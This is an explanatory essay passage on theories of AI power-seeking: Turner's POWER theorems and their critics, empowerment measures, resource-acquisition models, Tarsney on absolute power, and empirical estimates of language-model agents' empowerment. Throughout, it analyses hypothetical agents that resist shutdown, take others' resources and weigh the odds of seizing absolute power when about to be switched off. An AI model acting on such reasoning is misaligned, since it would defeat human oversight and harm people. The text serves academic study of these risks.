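Thorstad argues that even if most agents would avoid shutdown, it doesn't follow that they would seek power over humanity. Resistance to shutdown matters most if an agent is already pursuing a dangerous goal, because people can't stop it by switching it off. But the argument for catastrophe first has to show that agents are likely to pursue such goals, which the theorems don't do. Disempowering people might even reduce the agent's options, since it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

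The word "power" can hide this gap. If we know an agent's reward function, POWER is a rescaled measure of how well that agent can do, so an agent that likes shutdown best can seek POWER by shutting itself down. Thorstad points out that the theorems are compatible with this, and that shutting down would not give the agent illegitimate control over anyone or take away people's ability to lead good lives or influence their future.

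Turner and colleagues say that they don't yet formally understand when, or why, agents that seek POWER tend to disempower others, and that their results don't prove that superintelligent agents will seek power. They only conjecture that patient agents tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others. A defender could add that an agent may need some control over people to stop them from switching it off. But the control it needs could be as little as a locked door or as much as a world government, depending on its situation, and we can't work out which from a model with a single agent and no description of its rivals.

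Turner's view of what the theorems imply changed considerably. The introduction to his thesis goes well beyond the cautious wording of the 2021 paper. In it, he predicts that most possible formal objectives would give a highly intelligent AI an incentive to take over the world. He also says the theorems "suggest" that an agent would very probably resist correction, given that most goals conflict with ours.

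However, he already doubted that maximising an objective was the right way to think about building safe systems. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI risk research, he called it an unnatural frame for producing the properties we want from a powerful AI. He based this partly on the theorems, which describe a system that considers the outcomes it could bring about and picks the one that scores best under the rule it has been given.

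By 2023, Turner still thought the theorems were correct but considered them practically irrelevant to alignment, because they give an unrealistic picture of what reward does. The theorems assume that an agent pursues its reward function, whereas in training, reward is a signal that changes how a system behaves, and the system may never come to pursue it. This objection undermines the step from "most reward functions" to "most trained agents". *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, a 2022 follow-up, extends the theory to agents that need not be even approximately optimal.

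## Control as influence over later states

Average achievable value depends on which goals we average over, whereas a rival measure, empowerment, is defined without reference to goals. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced it in 2005 to measure how much an agent can influence what it will later observe. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) illustrates the idea with a corkscrew. Most people would prefer to own one even when they have no bottle to open, and they can tell this without imagining every way their lives might go.

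Salge and colleagues also hypothesise that evolved organisms behave as if maximising empowerment when they have no specific goal. They admit that nobody has yet established this.

### Influence in bits

Suppose you have a switch that controls a lamp in the next room, where an observer can see the lamp but not the switch. You turn the switch on or off equally often, so before looking at the lamp the observer has 1 bit of uncertainty about the switch, the amount in a fair coin toss. In general, the uncertainty about a variable $X$, called its entropy, is

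$$H(X) = -\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x).$$

If the lamp always matches the switch, seeing the lamp removes the whole bit. If someone has cut the wire, seeing the lamp removes nothing. If the lamp does the opposite of what the switch says one time in ten, the observer still has 0.47 bits of uncertainty after looking, so the lamp has provided 0.53 bits. This reduction in uncertainty is the mutual information between an action $A$ and a later state $S$:

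$$I(A;S) = H(A) - H(A \mid S) = H(S) - H(S \mid A).$$

If you left the switch on all day, the observer would learn nothing from the lamp, however good the wiring. To measure what you *could* do, we therefore take the largest mutual information that any way of choosing actions would produce. Engineers call this the capacity of a channel, and it is the highest rate at which a noisy telephone line, say, can carry messages reliably. Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its later observations:

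$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)} I(A;S).$$

The probabilities $p(a)$ serve only to score the agent's position. An agent with high empowerment doesn't have to act at random, or use its influence at all.

When chance plays no part, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach. In the running example, this gives log₂ 1 = 0 bits after going left and log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits after going right. At the start, empowerment depends on how many moves ahead we look. One move can lead to A or to the second choice, which gives 1 bit. Two moves can lead to four outcomes, which gives 2 bits.

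The earliest example of empowerment used a maze in which an agent could step to a neighbouring square or stay where it was. In five moves, the agent could reach 6 squares from the closed end of a long corridor, 11 from the middle of the corridor and 61 from the middle of a large open space. Its empowerment at these positions was 2.6, 3.5 and 5.9 bits, respectively.

When an agent can choose freely among outcomes that are certain, empowerment produces the same ranking as Pattanaik and Xu's rule of counting options, so a choice between three towel colours at the beach provides as many bits of empowerment as the choice between B, C and D. Salge and colleagues define empowerment in terms of what the agent can sense, so the three towels would provide none to an agent that couldn't tell them apart. But agents don't care about everything they can perceive. They may also care about outcomes they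 never perceive, as when someone sends money to a distant charity and never learns the result. That person gains no empowerment from having been able to help.

An agent that valued only empowerment would go right. If it could then wait, it would never choose B, C or D, because each leaves it with 0 bits of empowerment. Salge and colleagues accept that an agent maximising empowerment won't seek out a low-empowerment state, even if somebody wants it to reach that state.

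### Reach and effort

Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with steering physical systems, has an older notion called controllability. Under the standard definition, a system is controllable if, for any two states, some sequence of inputs can take it from the first to the second. Engineers ask separately how much effort this requires.

Suppose a trolley on a track moves $b$ metres for each unit of push, and effort is the square of the push. The trolley is controllable whenever $b$ is not zero. Moving it one metre takes 1 unit of effort if $b$ is 1, but 100 units if $b$ is 0.1.

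Empowerment combines reach and effort in one number if we limit the effort available. It also takes account of how well the agent can see the result. With a limit of $P$ on average effort, and normally distributed errors of variance $N$ in the agent's reading of the position, the trolley's empowerment is

$$\frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(1+\frac{b^2P}{N}\right).$$

If $P/N$ is 15, this is 2 bits when $b$ is 1 and about 0.1 bits when $b$ is 0.1. Without errors it would be infinite, since the agent could distinguish the results of arbitrarily small pushes. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses the general version for systems that can move in many directions, which divides the limited effort among those directions.

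### Influence over things that don't matter

Increasing a person's empowerment can leave them unable to achieve anything they want. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) describes a robot assisting a person who has one of four possible goals and three steps to achieve it. The robot can either unlock a board of seven switches unrelated to any of the goals, while blocking the way to all four, or freeze the switches and let the person achieve whichever goal they have.

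With the board unlocked, the person can flip one of the seven switches or none at each step. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits. With the board frozen, the person can achieve one of the four goals at one of the three steps, or achieve none, which makes 13 histories, or 3.7 bits. Counting only final states gives 6 bits and 2.3 bits. Either way, a robot that maximised the person's empowerment would unlock the board. Adding switches widens the gap without limit.

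Empowerment leaves goals out of its definition and counts every difference the agent can produce and detect, but we still have to decide which differences matter. A defender of empowerment could object that an observer who doesn't know the person's goals can't say that the switches are irrelevant. But treating every arrangement of the switches as a separate outcome that the person may care about brings back the problem with the towels.

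High empowerment doesn't guarantee that someone is good at achieving many different goals, but very low empowerment rules it out. Suppose a person can achieve any of four mutually exclusive goals with certainty. Anyone who sees the outcome can then work out which goal the person had. The goal can affect the outcome only through the person's actions, so those actions must be able to carry at least log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues extend this argument to people who sometimes fail. Someone who achieves each of two goals 90 per cent of the time needs at least 0.53 bits, the same amount that the unreliable lamp provided.

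The same researchers generated 50,000 random positions, each with eight actions and five possible outcomes. They ranked the positions by empowerment and by how reliably a person could bring about each outcome if they wanted it. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship. This setting favoured agreement, because every outcome was a possible goal and there were no irrelevant switches.

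### Cases where average achievable value does better

Turner and colleagues object that empowerment requires an arbitrary choice of how many steps to look ahead, and that it may not converge as that number grows. For example, suppose an agent starts in a hall with two side rooms and must move at every step. After an odd number of steps it is in one of the two rooms, so its empowerment is 1 bit. After an even number it is back in the hall, so its empowerment is 0. Average achievable value, by contrast, converges as the agent becomes more patient. If rewards are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, it approaches 7/12, because a very patient agent spends half its time in the hall and half in the better room.

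Turner and colleagues also describe two positions that have the same empowerment however many steps we look ahead, although one clearly offers more control. We can think of them as two hotels. Guests at both choose soup or salad for lunch. At one hotel, soup commits them to fish for dinner and salad commits them to curry. At the other, they can choose fish or curry whatever they had for lunch. Both hotels offer 1 bit of influence over lunch and 1 bit over dinner, but only the second can satisfy a guest who wants soup and curry. If the values of the four dishes are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, guests can get an average value of 0.62 per meal at the first hotel and 0.67 at the second.

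We can repair this by measuring influence over the whole day instead of one meal at a time, which gives 1 bit at the first hotel and 2 bits at the second. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an adjustment like this might work. However, counting whole histories also gives more credit for irrelevant effects, as when it raised the figure for the board of switches from 6 bits to 9.

### A test on the pair that no ranking can settle

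Empowerment, like average achievable value, ranks every pair of positions, so Tarsney's fifth proposition applies to it too. A short calculation shows where empowerment fails on the earlier choice between two options. The first option excludes one of three outcomes and leaves the others with probability 1/2 each. The second raises the probability of one outcome to 3/5 and leaves the others with 1/5 each.

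By symmetry, the agent achieves the capacity by picking each outcome equally often. An observer starts with log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits of uncertainty about which outcome the agent has excluded. If X then happens, the agent must have excluded Y or Z, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty, so excluding carries 0.58 bits. If the agent raises an outcome instead and X happens, there is a 3/5 chance that it raised X, a 1/5 chance that it raised Y and a 1/5 chance that it raised Z. That leaves 1.37 bits of uncertainty, so raising carries only 0.21 bits.

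Empowerment therefore ranks excluding far above raising. This prediction is wrong if nearly every agent is content with only one outcome, since such agents prefer to raise.

Some failure of this kind is unavoidable, but empowerment can also fail when the agent's utilities are independent and uniform. Average achievable value handles that case correctly here. Suppose the agent can raise an outcome's probability to 7/10 instead of 3/5, leaving each of the others with probability 3/20.

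| | Exclude one outcome | Raise one to 3/5 | Raise one to 7/10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 0.58 bits | 0.21 bits | 0.40 bits |
| Average achievable value | 0.625 | 0.600 | 0.638 |
| Agents that prefer this to excluding | – | 33% | 57% |

Most agents now prefer raising, and its average achievable value is higher, but excluding still has higher empowerment. For agents with these utilities, raising becomes the more common choice once it can give an outcome a probability above 2/3, but it has higher empowerment only once that probability exceeds about 0.77.

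The two measures disagree because bits measure how well an observer could infer the agent's action from the result. Excluding an outcome is informative because it makes one result impossible. The agent's gain from excluding an outcome depends on how much worse it is than the other two, but the formula for empowerment contains no utilities.

### Estimating the empowerment of language models

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026), in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*, propose empowerment as a way to evaluate AI agents without designing a separate test for every ability. They study language models that act over many steps, for example by browsing websites, and measure what they call effective empowerment, the information that an agent's actions carry about a randomly chosen later state, given how the agent tends to act. This can be far below capacity, which is the maximum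 of that information over all the ways the agent could act.

Their estimator, EELMA, works from written records of what an agent saw and did. It converts the text into lists of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1,2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" can count as the same state. It then learns to tell the observation that came later in the same run from observations taken from other runs. It does this once using only the present observation and once using the agent's action as well. The more the action helps, the more information the action carries about what happens next.

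Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on two small games where they could also directly calculate the quantity it estimates. The games were a grid puzzle, in which an agent pushes boxes around, and the Tower of Hanoi, in which it moves discs between three rods. EELMA's estimates for different states had a rank correlation of 0.80 to 0.94 with the direct calculations.

Effective empowerment also rose and fell with performance in these games. When the researchers stopped asking models to reason step by step before acting, the models earned less reward and their effective empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

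The results were less consistent in WebArena, a set of imitation websites on which agents carry out realistic tasks. Within three of the four kinds of site, effective empowerment had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.94 with reward, but each comparison involved only four models. The shopping site showed no clear relationship, perhaps because the hard part was reasoning about prices rather than navigating the site. Across all sites combined, the correlation was 0.39, still higher than for simpler measures such as the variety of pages visited.

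These comparisons also discount reward more the longer an agent takes. On the Reddit site, OpenAI's o3 completed 18 of 105 tasks and GPT-4o completed 15 of 106, yet o3 had the lower estimated empowerment, at 0.39 bits compared with 0.71 for GPT-4o. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems.

Some high scores reflected effects that were useless for the task, as with the board of switches. Qwen2.5-32B left the imitation Reddit for outside websites in about 40 per cent of its runs, which inflated its score without helping it complete tasks. In a customer-service test where every model did very badly, the smaller models scored higher because they made up invalid commands and received various error messages in return.

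### Why the correlation doesn't show that agents seek empowerment

Suppose an agent in the running example has already gone right and always chooses C. Its position has an empowerment of 1.58 bits, but its effective empowerment is 0, because it always makes the same choice and ends up in the same state. Now suppose researchers tell it in each run to reach B, C or D, chosen at random, and it always succeeds. Its effective empowerment rises to 1.58 bits, although it doesn't value having options any more than before. An agent that ignored its instructions and chose at random would also score 1.58 bits, but it would succeed only a third of the time.

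When researchers set varied tasks, a capable agent will tend to score high on empowerment just by doing what they ask. A good taxi driver ends up all over the city, but this doesn't show that the driver values having many places to go. Song and colleagues say that high empowerment does not necessarily mean that an agent is seeking power.

Their most suggestive experiment involved an administration site where the agent had to find a username and password before it could start work. When GPT-4o could remember its previous step, it logged in during 137 of 182 runs. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.27 bits, compared with −0.09 for invalid ones. The negative value reflects estimation error, since true mutual information can't be below zero. The estimate was higher for this important step even though it didn't use any reward for logging in.

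Logging in is a good example of a convergent instrumental goal, since many different tasks on the site required it. But the researchers had set that requirement, so an agent that cared only about its task would log in too. To find out whether agents seek empowerment for its own sake, researchers would have to offer them more access than their tasks require and see what the agents would give up to get it.

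## What a better position costs: resources, risk and rivals

How much an agent would give up for a better position depends on how much it values the improvement. In the running example, a random agent goes right with probability 3/4 when neither move carries a penalty. We can add a penalty for going right and see how quickly this probability falls to 1/2. Tarsney leaves such calculations to future research, but he notes that they become possible if we assume that the utilities of outcomes are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1.

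### How a price reduces the majority

Suppose going right costs $c$ in utility. An agent whose best outcome on the right is worth $m$ ends up with $m - c$, so it goes right if A is worth less than that. Since A is equally likely to have any value between 0 and 1, this happens with probability $m - c$, or never if $m$ is below $c$. We then average over the possible values of $m$. The highest of three uniform numbers has density $3m^2$, so the share of agents that go right is

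$$\int_c^1 (m-c)\,3m^2\,dm = \frac{3}{4} - c + \frac{c^4}{4}.$$

| Cost of going right | Share of agents that go right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.25 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 27% |
| 0.75 | 8% |

At first, each extra hundredth of cost deters about one agent in a hundred. Once the cost slightly exceeds a quarter of the utility scale, fewer than half of agents still go right. With 99 outcomes on the right instead of three, the share doesn't fall to one half until the cost reaches about 0.49. A cost of 0.5 keeps most agents from going right however many outcomes there are, because even a perfect outcome is then worth only 0.5, and A is better than that half the time.

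The figure of a quarter depends on how we compare costs between agents. The calculation uses the same cost for every agent on a common scale, although some agents care much more than others about which outcome they get. Suppose instead that the cost is a fixed fraction $c$ of the gap between each agent's own best and worst outcomes. A quarter of agents like A best and go left. Another quarter like A least and go right for any $c$ below 1. For the rest, A is equally likely to lie anywhere in the gap, so a fraction $1-c$ of them go right. The total share of agents going right is then $3/4 - c/2$, which falls to one half only when $c$ is 1/2.

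Other distributions of goals give a different pattern. If each outcome has a 10 per cent chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth 0, about 59 per cent of agents go right when it is free, because indifferent agents toss a coin. Any cost reduces this to 24 per cent, and raising the cost further makes no difference until it reaches 1. So the calculation shows that the advantage of having three options against one doesn't outweigh every possible cost, but it doesn't determine what cost a real agent would face. That depends on the agent's desires, as Gallow says of costs in general.

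### A model of resources

Benson-Tilsen and Soares ask when an agent would take resources from a part of the world it doesn't care about, and they explicitly describe both the resources and their uses.

Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent divides its resources among the regions, keeping some back if it likes, and chooses an action in each region. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there. The action and the region's present state determine the region's next state and the resources the agent gets back. The agent's new stock is what it kept plus what the regions returned. Resources can include technology, since some actions may require a particular machine.

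The agent values only the final state of the universe, and its utility is a sum over regions:

$$U(s) = U_1(s_1) + U_2(s_2) + \dots + U_n(s_n).$$

An agent is indifferent to a region if that region's term in its utility function is the same whatever happens there. It then has no final goals for the region, so anything it does there is purely instrumental.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a course of action in a region a "cheap lunch" if every step returns all the resources it used and at least one step yields something extra. If it needs no resources to begin with, it is a "free lunch". They prove three theorems about a region to which the agent is indifferent, or nearly so:

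1. If a cheap lunch there uses only resources that some optimal strategy leaves spare, then at least one optimal strategy takes new resources from the region.
2. If the resources from the cheap lunch would also let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then *every* optimal strategy takes new resources from the region.
3. The same is true of an agent that cares about the region, as long as the improvement elsewhere is greater than the most that the region's state could matter to it.

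The proof of the second theorem starts with any strategy that leaves the region's resources alone. By assumption, some other strategy achieves more elsewhere by using them, and the agent loses nothing in the region because it doesn't care what happens there. The first strategy is therefore not optimal. The theorem guarantees only that the agent takes some of the resources, not necessarily all of them.

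"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" uses a "Bit Universe" to show how much an agent might take. Each region is a row of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a digit, which destroys it and yields one unit of energy, or spend one unit to change a 0 into a 1. In one example, the agent wants as many 1s as possible in its home region, which contains four 0s. Using only that region, it can burn two digits and change the other two, for a score of 2. If a neighbouring region also has four digits, it can burn those and change all four 0s at home, for a score of 4.

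An agent that doesn't care about the neighbouring region therefore burns all of it. A little concern for the neighbours may not protect them at all, because by the third theorem the agent still burns their region if it values leaving them untouched at less than 2. It leaves the region alone if that value is above 2.

### What the model assumes about prices

In this example, nobody guards the neighbouring region. Suppose instead that it has a fence, and that the agent must first burn digits at home to supply the energy to break through. If breaking through takes one unit of energy, the agent has three digits left to change and scores 3, so taking the neighbours' resources is still worthwhile. If it takes two units, the agent scores 2, the same as if it stayed at home. If it takes three, the agent scores 1 and should leave the neighbours alone.

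The theorems don't cover these cases, because breaking the fence uses up resources and so is not a cheap lunch. The definition is stricter than the explanation that goes with it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares give the example of solar panels, which take a lot of energy to build and later return it. But every step of a cheap lunch has to return what it used, so the panels qualify only if one step is long enough to include both building them and recovering the energy.

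The fence also affects whether the agent trades. Suppose the neighbours offer it two units of energy to leave them alone. It can change two digits with that energy, then burn one of the others to change the last, for a score of 3. Trading is better than staying at home (2), but worse than taking everything from an unguarded region (4). If getting past the fence takes two units, trading is the best of the three. Waser suggests that trade and cooperation are convergent. Benson-Tilsen and Soares similarly accept that an agent will cooperate with people when this is the easiest way to get resources from them, but they expect it to stop if it becomes so powerful that it could get far more by force.

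They doubt that costs would protect us from an agent like that. Each square metre of land receives roughly 10 million joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on it holds about ten times that amount. The far greater supply of energy elsewhere in the solar system doesn't help either, since an agent that can use both sources has no reason to leave one of them unused.

These figures measure how much the agent could gain by taking resources, but not how much it would use up in taking them from people who object. In the model, the agent can act in every region at every step, knows exactly what each action will do, and has no deadline. An agent that wanted its milk as soon as possible might not have time to collect resources from the asteroid belt or to take ours. Regions also affect each other only through the agent's resources, so the model has no direct way to represent the inhabitants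 of one region retaliating in another. Benson-Tilsen and Soares say that the model can handle other agents only if we assume the agent has some general way of predicting what will happen in regions that contain them.

Thorstad classes the result as a claim about how an agent trades some values off against others, and thinks that it doesn't rely on convergence. This is only partly right, because the second theorem does establish a kind of convergence, in that it applies to agents that want completely different things elsewhere. But it assumes that they don't care what happens in the region where people live, which is a claim about their final goals. If we drew utilities for the region's states at random, almost no agent would be exactly indifferent. Many would still interfere, since the present state of the region would rarely be the one they liked best. However, this argument depends on assigning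 a separate utility to every arrangement of the region, as in the towels example.

### Risking a bad outcome

An agent may also have to pay for a better position by running a risk. Tarsney describes a choice between a weaker position $w$, which the agent can have for certain, and a gamble that leads to a stronger position $s$ with probability $1-p$ and to a bad outcome $b$ with probability $p$. An expected-utility maximiser takes the gamble if

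$$p < \frac{u(s)-u(w)}{u(s)-u(b)}.$$

The numerator is what the agent gains if the gamble succeeds, and the denominator is the difference between success and failure. If interiority ranks $s$ above $w$, every agent that isn't indifferent to everything would accept some risk, but if only inclusion ranks $s$ above $w$, agents with no use for the extra lotteries would accept no risk.

Consider again the two positions in which X, Y and Z each have a probability of 1/3 unless the agent intervenes. The agent can move 0.1 of probability between them in the weaker position and 0.2 in the stronger one. If a failed attempt to reach the stronger position brings the agent's own worst outcome, the greatest risk of failure it will accept is between about 11.5 and 19 per cent, depending on how much it likes the middle outcome. Every agent would therefore accept a 10 per cent risk.

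This guarantee depends on failure leading to X, Y or Z. Suppose it leads instead to a fourth outcome, a disaster that the agent would not otherwise face. An agent that values X at 1, Y at 0.5, Z at 0 and the disaster at −10 accepts a risk of less than 1 per cent. The stronger position no longer extends the agent's influence in every direction, since neither position lets the agent influence whether the disaster happens.

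Tarsney thinks the most interesting probabilities to calculate would be for agents that have only a limited chance of success and must pay a high cost if they fail. In the running example, suppose that going right costs $c$ whatever happens and succeeds with probability $r$, and that an agent that fails gets nothing. When $c$ is less than $r$, the share of agents that go right is

$$r\left(\frac{3}{4} - \frac{c}{r} + \frac{c^4}{4r^4}\right).$$

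With a cost of 0.1 and an even chance of success, this is about 28 per cent, so going right is no longer convergent even in the weak sense. But that may not be reassuring if the agent is dangerous. Tarsney remarks that an even chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to worry about, and the same could be said of 28 per cent if the goals of real agents were anything like random.

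### Absolute power

Tarsney argues that the gaps in his rankings matter less if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, which he defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can do anything it could do from any other position, so no agent can do better elsewhere. Inclusion therefore ranks absolute power above every position that falls short of it.

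Many agents would also give up a lot of utility for a free choice of A, B, C or D. Suppose the alternative is an equal chance of each, with utilities independent and uniform as before. Every agent prefers the free choice, and about 64 per cent still prefer it when we subtract 0.25 from the utility it gives them. The same subtraction removes the majority in the running example.

No real agent could bring about every outcome with certainty. Tarsney replies that *nearly* absolute power would be nearly as attractive, because small changes in what an agent can do make only small differences to its expected utility. The value of the position does change only slightly, but the share of agents that choose it can change much more. If the alternative is A for certain, 7/8 of random agents choose absolute power, including half of those that like A best. If power lets an agent bring about its chosen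 outcome with a probability of only 0.99, all the agents that like A best take A instead, and the share choosing power falls to just under 3/4.

A greater difficulty is that an agent can only choose to try for absolute power. If the attempt might fail, the agent can't use it to bring about A with certainty, so inclusion again leaves the attempt unranked against a safe alternative that leads to A. Set the agent's best outcome at 1 and its worst at 0, and suppose failure brings the worst. The agent should then try only if its chance of success is greater than the value of its safe alternative. If it can expect 0.9 by living peacefully, it needs a better than 90 per cent chance. If it can expect only 0.2, perhaps because people are about to switch it off, a 25 per cent chance is enough.

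Tarsney similarly says that absolute or near-absolute power will tempt most agents unless their prospects without it are already very good or the disadvantages of seeking it are very large. He also describes a future in which AI agents live among many others of comparable strength, much as people do now. Even the most powerful individuals couldn't hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing power would be risky and would rule out some attractive options. Convergence might then be little help in predicting what agents will do. Rivals of similar strength make an agent's bid for power less likely to succeed, and if they are willing to trade, they also improve its prospects without one. Whether near-absolute power will be attainable depends on technology and politics, and can't be derived from the theorems.

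### When one agent's power reduces another's

Tarsney points out that one agent's power, in his sense, doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. Suppose some friends ordering a pizza all want mushrooms and green peppers, but are so deferential that if any one of them suggested something else, the others would go along with it. Each can get any pizza with certainty, so each has absolute power. Tarsney thinks that power must become at least partly rivalrous when agents want different things and won't defer to each other, since I can get the pizza I want only if you can't prevent it.

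This is right about a shared pizza, but agents can also be rivals because they want the same thing. Suppose Ana and Ben have both gone right, and Ana chooses first. B, C and D could be places with room for only one person each, or outcomes that affect both people, like toppings on a shared pizza. If Ben were on his own, he would get 3/4 on average.

| Ben's tastes | One place each | One outcome for both |
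|---|---|---|
| the same as Ana's | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| unrelated to Ana's | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| the opposite of Ana's | 3/4 | 1/4 |

*Ben's average utility when Ana chooses first*

When they need separate places, Ben does worst if he shares Ana's tastes, because she takes the place he wanted. When a single outcome affects them both, he does worst if his tastes are opposite to hers. If their tastes are unrelated, Ana's choice leaves him worse off in both cases, even though she has nothing against him.

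Ana and Ben compete less when there are more places. With 100 places instead of three and unrelated tastes, Ben loses only about 0.0001 on average. But this assumes that Ana needs only one place. The agent in the Bit Universe can use energy from every region for as long as it has 0s left to change, so its neighbours can't rely on there being enough for everyone.

Similar considerations apply to the conjecture by Turner and colleagues that patient agents will accumulate resources to the detriment of others. Thorstad suggests one way to defend it, though he says it needs more argument: an agent might need as many resources as possible, both to have more options itself and to stop people from using those resources to take its options away. Judging by the table, a defender would have to show that the resources are scarce relative to what the agent can use, or that the agent and other people care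 about the same outcomes and disagree about them.

Stavrianos, in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games*, extends average achievable value to several players. A player's power is the best average reward they could get, given how the others actually play, averaged over the goals they might have. He proves that in a constant-sum game, where the players' rewards always add up to the same total, their powers add up to at least that total. The sum equals that total only at a Nash equilibrium, where no player could do better by changing strategy alone.

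For example, suppose Ana and Ben each show one side of a coin. Ana wins 1 if the sides match, and Ben wins 1 if they differ. If both always show heads, Ana's power is 1, and so is Ben's, because he could win every time by switching to tails. Their powers add up to 2, although they can only win 1 between them. If Ben chooses at random and Ana shows heads 60 per cent of the time, her power is 0.5 and his is 0.6. If both choose at random, each has a power of 0.5, and the total falls to 1.

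Stavrianos concludes that power becomes scarcer as agents get smarter, because they stop making mistakes that others could exploit. A commenter found this rather obvious, but Turner, who supervised the project, replied that he had at first expected the players' total power to be constant regardless of how they played. A larger limitation is that the theorem assumes a constant-sum game, in which the players' interests are completely opposed, so it can't be used to determine whether AI systems and people would be opponents in the first place.

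In games at the other extreme, all players receive the same reward. Stavrianos suspects that each player then has as much power as they would if everyone else did exactly what that player wanted. This needs a further condition, because agents with identical goals can still lack power if they fail to coordinate on the best outcome. Suppose Ana and Ben each get 1 if they both go to the Italian restaurant, 0.5 if they both go to the Thai one, and nothing if they go to different ones. If each expects the other to go to the Thai restaurant, neither can get more than 0.5 by changing plans alone. A follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, treats the two kinds of game as the ends of a general relationship between how far players' interests agree and how scarce power is.

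Most real cases lie between these extremes. Harris simulated two agents with independent goals moving around a grid, and found stronger instrumental effects when they could not occupy the same square. This fits the table, where Ben's loss in the first column occurs only because each place has room for one.

An agent could also gain power and use it to give people more. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes giving AI systems the objective of increasing human power, measured by combining the power of many people into one number. "Soft" maximisation means favouring actions with higher scores without always choosing the highest. The paper cautiously suggests that this might be safer than directly maximising a utility function. Such a system could still have instrumental reasons to acquire resources, but it would have a final reason not to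 take them from people if that reduced what they could do.

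## From ideal choosers to trained systems

The agents in the theorems know what they want and always find the best way to get it. Trained systems make mistakes, and if they have goals at all, training has shaped those goals. In 2021, Turner and colleagues left it to future work to extend their theory from optimal policies to learned ones. Two later papers each relax one of these idealisations, one by allowing agents that choose badly and the other by considering only goals that fit the agent's training.

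### Agents that don't choose the best option

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli replace the optimal agent with any procedure that takes a parameter $\theta$ and gives the probabilities of going left and right. The parameter could be a utility function, or the reward function that developers use in training. The procedure is **retargetable** from left to right if there is a single rearrangement $\phi$ of the parameter, such as swapping the utilities of A and B, that reverses every preference for left:

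$$p(\text{left}\mid\theta) > p(\text{right}\mid\theta)\;\Rightarrow\; p(\text{left}\mid\phi\cdot\theta) < p(\text{right}\mid\phi\cdot\theta).$$

Here $\phi\cdot\theta$ is the parameter after the rearrangement.

Sometimes several rearrangements work, like the three swaps in the running example, which showed that right has a majority of at least three to one. If $n$ rearrangements never turn two assignments of utilities into the same one, at least $n$ times as many assignments favour right as left.

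This argument doesn't depend on the agent being optimal. Suppose the four outcomes have utilities 3, 2, 1 and 0 in some order. The table shows how many of the 24 possible orders make each first step more likely under different procedures.

| How the agent chooses its outcome | Right more likely | Left more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Takes the worst | 18 | 6 | 0 |
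| Takes each outcome with probability proportional to $e^u$, where $u$ is its utility | 18 | 6 | 0 |
| Picks at random among outcomes worth at least 2 | 12 | 0 | 12 |
| Draws two at random (possibly the same one twice) and takes the better | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Picks any outcome at random | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| Always takes A | 0 | 24 | 0 |

The theorem covers every procedure in the table except the last, which isn't retargetable because changing the utilities doesn't affect it. The theorem also covers agents that choose at random from some top fraction of their options.

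An agent that picks its outcome at random goes right with probability 3/4 because three of the four outcomes are on the right. It gains nothing from being able to choose between them. So the theorem predicts the behaviour of many more agents than before, but instrumental convergence is supposed to be about agents that go right as a means to something, and some of these agents don't.

The prediction also depends on whether the agent selects outcomes or single actions. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a random destination and turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that picked its first move at random would go right only half the time. Suppose four of the player's five possible actions at the start of the video game Montezuma's Revenge were fatal. An agent that considered only the immediate reward for each action, with rewards assigned at random,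 would probably die, whereas one that chose based on where it would end up would usually stay alive.

Whether real training is retargetable over outcomes is an empirical question. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, never learned to leave the first room of Montezuma's Revenge, so changing the rewards for items in other rooms couldn't make it collect them. A better algorithm might stay in the first room to get a key, but leave to find a sword if developers swapped the two items' rewards. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that training methods will become more retargetable as they improve, since developers want methods that can teach many tasks.

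This partly answers Turner's own objection that trained systems may not pursue their reward. The theorem requires only that changing the reward changes what the trained system brings about, however the system works internally. But the claim now covers most rearrangements of the training reward rather than most goals, and developers don't choose rewards by rearranging numbers. Thorstad expects many of his criticisms of the original theorem to apply to its successors, and the one about how rewards are chosen still applies.

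Developers could also keep part of the reward fixed, for example by imposing the same large penalty for going right whatever the task. If we then rearrange only the task rewards, the trained system may go left in all 24 cases, like the agent that always takes A. The theorem doesn't show how well such a penalty would work in situations that never came up in training.

### Goals that fit the training

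Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, consider this kind of new situation. They assume that an agent learns a goal, which they represent as a reward function. This function may differ from the reward its developers used. The **training-compatible goal set** contains every reward function for which the agent's actions in training were the best available.

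One example is CoinRun, a video game in which researchers trained an agent to reach a coin at the end of each level. The training was consistent with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

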